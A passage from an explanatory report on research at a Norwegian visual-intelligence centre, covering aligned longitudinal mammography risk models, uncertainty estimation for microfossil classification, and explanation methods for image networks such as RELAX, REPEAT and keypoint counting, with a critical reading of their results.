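where b is a baseline and each h is zero or more, so the five-year risk can never be lower than the one-year risk. A standard function converts z(t) into a probability. If a woman's follow-up ends after three years without cancer, training ignores years four and five, much as one can ignore unlabelled organs in a CT scan.

The group used two public data sets. EMBED, from Emory University in the United States, has 364,564 mammograms of 23,256 patients, taken on machines from three manufacturers. CSAW-CC, from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, covers 873 women with cancer and 7,850 without, all examined on one manufacturer's machines. The main measure was the C-index, roughly the percentage of pairs of women in which the model assigns the higher risk to the one who gets cancer first. Random guessing would score 50.

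| Use of the earlier mammogram | US data | Swedish data |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| Added without alignment | 64.0 | 65.9 |
| Alignment left to the risk network | 70.9 | 67.6 |
| Shifts calculated from features | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| Shifts calculated from images, applied to images | 72.3 | 70.2 |
| Shifts calculated from images, applied to features | 74.7 | 70.4 |

Without alignment, the earlier image did not help in either data set. It may have made the results worse, but the margins of error overlap and the Swedish difference is under one point. With alignment, it added seven points in the American data and almost four in the Swedish.

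Smoother alignment could make prediction worse. When the network calculated shifts from features, 2.7 percent of the points in the American data folded over one another, which real tissue cannot do. A penalty almost eliminated the folds, but the C-index fell from 72.2 to 70.6. Developers therefore have to check both whether an alignment looks anatomically correct and whether it helps prediction.

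### More views, more history and a different hospital

The 2025 model used one X-ray view of the breast and one earlier examination. *Longitudinal Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (2026) added the second standard view. *Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories* (Thrun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a further version that uses up to three earlier examinations and weights each examination by its content and age. This version also works for women attending screening for the first time.

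They tested all three models on the data set each had trained on and on the other one:

| Model | US, trained on US | US, trained on Swedish | Swedish, trained on Swedish | Swedish, trained on US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One view, one earlier examination | 74.7 | 64.7 | 70.4 | 63.6 |
| Two views, one earlier examination | 81.4 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| Two views, up to three earlier examinations | 81.2 | 72.9 | 77.1 | 72.5 |

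In the American data, the two-view model with one earlier examination scored 81.4. Its score fell to 70.8 without the second view, but only to 77.8 without the earlier examination. Much of the progress on these data since 2025 thus comes from using both views rather than from a longer history.

Every model did worse on data from elsewhere. The newest lost 8.3 points on the American data when trained on the Swedish data, and 4.6 points on the Swedish data when trained on the American. Using a longer history of examinations improved its results on the Swedish data only when it had trained on that data. A hospital that tested the model only on images from the training source would overestimate both its accuracy and the value of older examinations. The two-view models' performance still dropped less than the 2025 model's, which is a good reason to prefer them.

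The results are also strongest for the near future. In the Swedish data, the newest model's AUC, a related measure, was 82.5 for cancer within one year but 72.3 for cancer within five years, lower than the 2025 model's 75.2. In the American data, 57 percent of the cancer cases were diagnosed within a year of the mammogram. Some of those tumours were probably already visible, and in four example patients the model's attention was concentrated on tumour areas that clinicians had marked. The model may therefore be partly detecting cancer early rather than predicting risk. That would still be valuable, but more for deciding whether to re-examine the current mammogram than for deciding how often to screen a woman over the next five years.

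Forskning.no's *Slik kan legene tidligere oppdage flere tilfeller av brystkreft* (2026), an article that UiT produced and paid for, accurately presents the model as a tool that doctors might use in future. Thrun and colleagues call for tests at several independent centres and for prospective studies, which follow women forward in time. Neither data set includes women from the Norwegian screening programme, which about 250,000 attend each year. The Swedish data set also has a much higher proportion of cancer cases than ordinary screening would, so the model's probabilities would need recalibrating before a doctor could read them as a woman's risk.

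## Measuring uncertainty and explaining predictions

Visual Intelligence's third research challenge, confidence and uncertainty, is to measure reliably how uncertain each prediction is. The fourth is to show what a prediction depends on. The centre has called this fourth challenge both "explainability and reliability" and "reliability and interpretability".

A classification network usually gives a percentage for each class. If it is right only 80 times out of 100 when it gives 95 percent, it is overconfident. A network is well calibrated when its percentages match how often it is right. It can still make many mistakes, as long as it gives low percentages when it does. Calibration matters to partners such as KSAT, whose customers have to act fast.

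A prediction can be uncertain because the data is noisy or because there is too little of it. A blurred photograph of a shell may fit two species equally well, and more training images won't change that. A network that has seen only three examples of a rare species is also unreliable, but more examples would help. One way to tell the two cases apart is to train several networks from different random starting points. Suppose five networks estimate the chance that a shell belongs to species A. If all five give 50 percent, the image is probably ambiguous. If three give 95 percent and two give 5 percent, the networks have learned different rules, which suggests too little data. The averages, 50 and 59 percent, are similar, so a user also needs to see how much the networks disagree.

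Explanations can mislead in a similar way. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it reflects what the model computes. For example, a network might recognise tumours by a text label that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. A map highlighting the tumour would then look convincing but be false, whereas a faithful map would highlight the corner and reveal the fault, even though it would look wrong.

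### Networks and geologists on the same microfossils

Foraminifera are microorganisms whose shells collect on the seabed. Geologists identify them to study past climates, monitor the marine environment and explore for oil and gas. *Quantifying uncertainty in foraminifera classification* (Martinsen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared neural networks with four senior geologists on accuracy and uncertainty. The centre helped fund the work.

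The material came from sediment cores in the Barents Sea region, taken at depths of about 100 to 700 metres. Martinsen, Sørensen and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Data for: Quantifying Uncertainty in Foraminifera Classification*, list these images:

| Class | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed-dwelling, shell built from grains | 258 | 65 |
| Seabed-dwelling, chalky shell | 380 | 65 |
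| Floating | 332 | 65 |
| Sediment grains | 341 | 65 |
| Total | 1,311 | 260 |

The researchers picked the specimens by hand before photographing them, so the labels are very reliable. The geologists then classified the 260 test images in a multiple-choice questionnaire and stated how confident they were. The researchers used these answers as a human benchmark for networks that used several methods of estimating uncertainty.

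The networks reached human-level performance. Averaging the predictions of several networks, or one network's predictions for slightly altered copies of the same image, could improve both the classifications and the uncertainty estimates. The geologists' doubts were also a useful sign of where errors would occur. The publisher, KeAi, adds in its press release *AI matches human experts in classifying microscopic organisms* (2025) that the networks' estimates were at times better than the experts'. It also describes the 260 images as training data, which would have invalidated the comparison, but the data set lists them as test images.

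"Human-level" is only a rough description because the test was small. If a network classifies 90 percent of 260 images correctly, the margin of error is almost four percentage points either way, and four geologists are a small sample of the profession. The networks also only had to sort images into four broad groups, which is easier than the task that motivated the work, since Martinsen and colleagues want to avoid overlooking rare species.

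Every test image also belonged to one of those groups, but a real sample may contain something the network was not trained on. Another research group examined that problem in *Robust decision‐making via uncertainty quantification in deep learning models*. Standard networks tended to be overconfident about unfamiliar microfossils, while three methods for estimating uncertainty could flag them.

### Explaining a representation by hiding parts of the image

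Most explanation methods start from a single output, such as the score for "tumour", and work out which pixels raised or lowered it. A representation is a long list of numbers rather than a single score. Some systems use representations directly. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) describes one that compares them to find CT liver images similar to a new one. A doctor might ask why two scans count as similar, but there is no predicted class to explain.

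The Tromsø group developed RELAX for such cases. *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) hides random parts of an image and measures how much the representation changes. The paper appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2023, and newer methods have built on it.

Let sₙ be the cosine similarity between the representation of the full image and that of the image under mask n. A value of 1 means that hiding those parts did not change the representation's direction. Let Mₙ(i) be 1 if mask n leaves pixel i visible and 0 if it hides it. The importance of the pixel is then

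R(i) = Σₙ sₙMₙ(i) / Σₙ Mₙ(i),

which is the average similarity over the masks that leave the pixel visible. The uncertainty is the variance of those similarities:

U(i) = Σₙ (sₙ − R(i))² Mₙ(i) / (Σₙ Mₙ(i) − 1).

The group's code uses this version. The paper's basic formula, R(i) = (1/N) Σₙ sₙMₙ(i), divides by the number of masks N instead, which gives nearly the same ranking if the masks hide all pixels about equally often.

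Here is an invented example with three regions and three masks:

| Region | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | Importance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | visible | visible | hidden | 0.85 | 0.005 |
| Branch | visible | hidden | visible | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| Sky | hidden | visible | visible | 0.55 | 0.125 |
| Similarity sₙ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | | |

The representation barely changes as long as the bird is visible, so the bird gets high importance and low uncertainty. The branch's score is uncertain because it depends on whether the bird is also visible.

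Three masks are far too few in practice, and the group used 3,000. Wickstrøm and colleagues state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99 percent probability. Their formula, N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²) for an error t and a failure probability δ, requires about 26,500 masks to guarantee that. With 3,000, it guarantees only an error below 0.03 with the same probability. The slip probably matters little, because the errors they measured were much smaller than the formula's limit.

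An average can also obscure how regions jointly affect the similarity. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 whenever at least one bird is visible and 0.3 otherwise, and the masks hide each region half the time. With one bird in the image, the bird scores 0.9 and the sky 0.6. With two birds, the sky's score rises to 0.75, although the sky still doesn't affect the similarity.

### Does a convincing explanation describe the model?

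The group first checked whether RELAX highlighted the objects in photographs. On one standard collection, with a network trained on labelled images, the pixel RELAX rated most important lay inside an object 72.6 percent of the time. The best of three gradient methods, which measure how small changes to each pixel affect the representation, reached 67.1 percent. Then 13 people chose their preferred explanation for each of ten images. RELAX and a variant that leaves out uncertain pixels together received 108 of the 130 votes. The participants included Inger Solheim, the centre's administrative coordinator, so they were not entirely independent of the group.

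Explanations score higher on both tests when they look plausible. Participants chose the explanation closest to how they would explain the important content of the image. In the example of the hospital's text label, the false map that highlights the tumour would win the vote, and the faithful map would lose points for missing the object.

In *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), Schuster and Boge, philosophers at TU Dortmund, raise this objection to explainable AI in general. Many methods work from outside a model and simplify its behaviour, so their explanations may reflect patterns in the data or quirks of the method. There is usually no correct explanation to compare them with. Agreement between methods is some evidence, but methods can agree and all be wrong. They therefore want each method to give consistent results in related cases before anyone counts its agreement with others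 as support.

RELAX partly addresses this, because it runs the network itself on every masked image. If the network ignored the tumour and relied on the text label, hiding that label should change the representation. The group also tested faithfulness by comparing the importance scores with the effect of pixels on a classifier. With the network trained on labels, the correlation was again 18.3 percent for RELAX and at most 15.4 percent for the gradient methods. Leaving out uncertain pixels raised RELAX's correlation to 23.6 percent, but lowered it from 21.3 to 18.3 percent for one of the two self-supervised networks.

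However, the test used AlexNet as the classifier, not one of the networks that RELAX was explaining. A pixel can matter to one network and not to another, so the test shows that RELAX finds generally useful pixels rather than the ones a particular model uses. The correlations are also low for every method.

### From fluctuating scores to important pixels

RELAX's uncertainty measures how much the similarities vary, but a user usually wants to know whether a pixel matters. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two pixels that both score 5.6, where any score above 2 counts as important. The first score varies by 0.1 and the second by 1.2. RELAX would assign the second pixel a higher uncertainty, even though both are clearly important.

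REPEAT, which the group presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, runs RELAX ten times with about 1,000 new masks each time. In each run, it marks a pixel as important if its score is at least the image's average. If a pixel is marked as important in a share p of the runs, its uncertainty is p(1 − p). This is zero when all ten runs agree and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly.

The full method instead weights each vote by the pixel's score relative to the highest score in that run. Even a pixel that passes in all ten runs gets p = 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.16 if its score is 80 percent of the highest each time. The size of the score therefore still affects the uncertainty, which is part of what the group wanted to avoid.

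The group tested REPEAT on ResNet50, a conventional image network, and on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and can relate every patch to every other from the first layer.

One test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. If an uncertainty map depends on what the network learned, it should then become more disordered. REPEAT's maps became 48 percent more disordered for ResNet50 and 13 percent more disordered for the transformer on one collection. The maps from RELAX and three gradient methods became slightly more orderly.

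Another test measured whether uncertainty was higher for unfamiliar images than for everyday photographs. The table gives the AUROC, roughly the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than an everyday photograph. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the unfamiliar image always gets the lower uncertainty.

| Unfamiliar images | Network | RELAX | REPEAT |
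|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | ResNet50 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Satellite images | Vision transformer | 0.000 | 0.973 |
| Small pictures of clothing | ResNet50 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| Small pictures of clothing | Vision transformer | 0.000 | 0.001 |

REPEAT is a large improvement in three cases and fails completely in the fourth. Wickstrøm and colleagues suspect that the plain black background of the clothing pictures causes the failure, because the transformer's patches there are rated unimportant with high confidence. If they are right, REPEAT could also fail on CT and ultrasound images, which have large black areas too.

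The random-weights test is relevant to faithfulness, because an explanation that does not depend on the trained weights cannot be faithful. But passing the test does not prove that an explanation is faithful, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. The group tested REPEAT's explanations for location, simplicity and stability under small changes, but did not use the faithfulness test from RELAX.

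REPEAT is also slow because it runs the network about 10,000 times per image. UiT's profile of Jenssen lists two newer methods, NEM-U (2024) and NEMt (2025), in which a second neural network learns to generate the explanation mask. This is faster, but the user also has to trust the second network.

### Models that explain themselves

Researchers can make the explanation part of the prediction instead of explaining a finished model from outside. In *ProtoVAE*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) set three requirements for such a model. First, its concepts must drive the prediction and be visible as images. Second, the concepts must not overlap. Third, the model must be as accurate as an ordinary one while giving stable and faithful explanations.

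ProtoVAE learns five or ten prototypes for each class, which are typical examples in the form of representations. A part of the network called the decoder can turn them into pictures. A new image with representation z gets a similarity to each prototype φ:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where d is the distance between z and φ, and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.001, a squared distance of 0 gives 6.9, a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69 and a squared distance of 9 gives 0.11, so close prototypes count far more than distant ones. The model then adds up the similarities with fixed weights for each class to make its prediction.

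This did not reduce accuracy. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, ProtoVAE classified 84.6 percent correctly. An ordinary network with the same encoder, the part that produces z, classified 83.9 percent correctly, and ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype model, 67.8 percent. On photographed house numbers, ProtoVAE and the ordinary network were almost equally accurate. These are small, simple images, very different from the scans and radar images of the centre's partners.

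The prototypes faithfully explain the last step, because the model computes its answer from them, but they do not show why the encoder placed an image near a particular prototype. Gautam and colleagues use a separate explanation method to trace the similarity back through the encoder to the pixels responsible, and the faithfulness objection applies to that method too.

ProtoVAE also has to train its whole network together with the prototypes, which is less practical now that many researchers start from a large pretrained vision transformer.

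### What vision transformers learn, layer by layer

In *From Colors to Classes* (2025), Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, including Jenssen, investigated what such transformers contain. The centre funded part of the work. The team examined four transformers with 12 layers each. For each of the 768 output neurons in a layer, they recorded which of 113,305 images activated it most, and an automatic method chose the best-fitting label from 20,000 English words.

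Early layers responded mostly to colours, middle layers often to textures, and late layers to objects, animals and plants. In the first layer of one model, 19 neurons had the label "green". The number of different concepts roughly doubled from early to late layers. Conventional image networks follow a similar order, but their design forces them to start with small details. Transformers can use the whole image from the start, so they could have followed a different order.

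Further training on a specific task usually reduced the number of concepts. After training on microscope images of blood cells, the models had more neurons for colours and textures and fewer for objects and activities. This is a sensible adaptation, though Dorszewski and colleagues expect such a model also to lose some of its general ability.

The analysis covers only about 40 percent of the neurons in each layer, those whose labels fitted better than average. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things and have no simple label. A label also describes what activates a neuron but doesn't show whether the model uses that neuron for a given prediction. Researchers could test this by switching off the "green" neurons and checking which predictions change.

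### Counting matching keypoints

Keypoint Counting Classifiers turn an existing vision transformer into a self-explaining model without further training. Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Keypoint Counting Classifiers*, use three steps:

1. Separate the object from the background and divide it into about 8 or 12 segments. The centre of each segment is a keypoint, and the average of the transformer's features in the segment describes it.
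2. Compare the keypoints with those of ten labelled example images per class. Two keypoints match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour.
3. Count the matches for each class. If three of five matches are with fox sparrows and two with ovenbirds, the model predicts a fox sparrow.

The user sees the matching points and can count them. The method classified 82.2 percent of images correctly among 200 bird species and 90.0 percent among breeds of cats and dogs, but only 44.8 percent among car models. A similar system with a trained classifier reached 85.2, 95.2 and 93.5 percent, so training is still necessary for fine distinctions like those between cars.

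The number of matches is a faithful explanation of the prediction, since it is the whole decision rule. It is less clear what each match means, because a transformer mixes information from all parts of the image. Two keypoints on a beak may match partly because of the wings or the background. Changing everything except the beak and checking whether the keypoints still match would help settle this, but the group did not report such a test. The first step also relies on two other large models to find the object.

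The group tested how people use the explanations. It showed 51 participants a mix of right and wrong predictions and asked whether each prediction was correct. Most participants had a fair knowledge of AI but knew little about birds. The other two methods, PIP-Net and KMEx, were existing self-explaining models.

| Explanation | Right predictions recognised | Wrong predictions recognised | Average |
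|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around matching parts (PIP-Net) | 78% | 46% | 62% |
| Heatmap and a similar image (KMEx) | 86% | 36% | 61% |
| Matching keypoints | 88% | 35% | 62% |

Participants rated the keypoints as the best explanations and found them easier to understand than the boxes, but the average was almost the same for all three methods. Participants accepted more correct predictions with keypoints than with boxes. They also seemed to accept more wrong ones, although that difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Even when the prediction was wrong, they rated the quality of the keypoint matches 3.1 out of 4.

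Wickstrøm and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to trust automatic systems, and note that users who did reject a prediction felt more confident with keypoints. The study had no group that saw no explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations made people more trusting. It also tested amateurs on birds, while a radiologist or marine biologist might notice a bad match more easily. A more demanding study would give such experts a model with a known fault, like the hospital's text label, and count how many find it.
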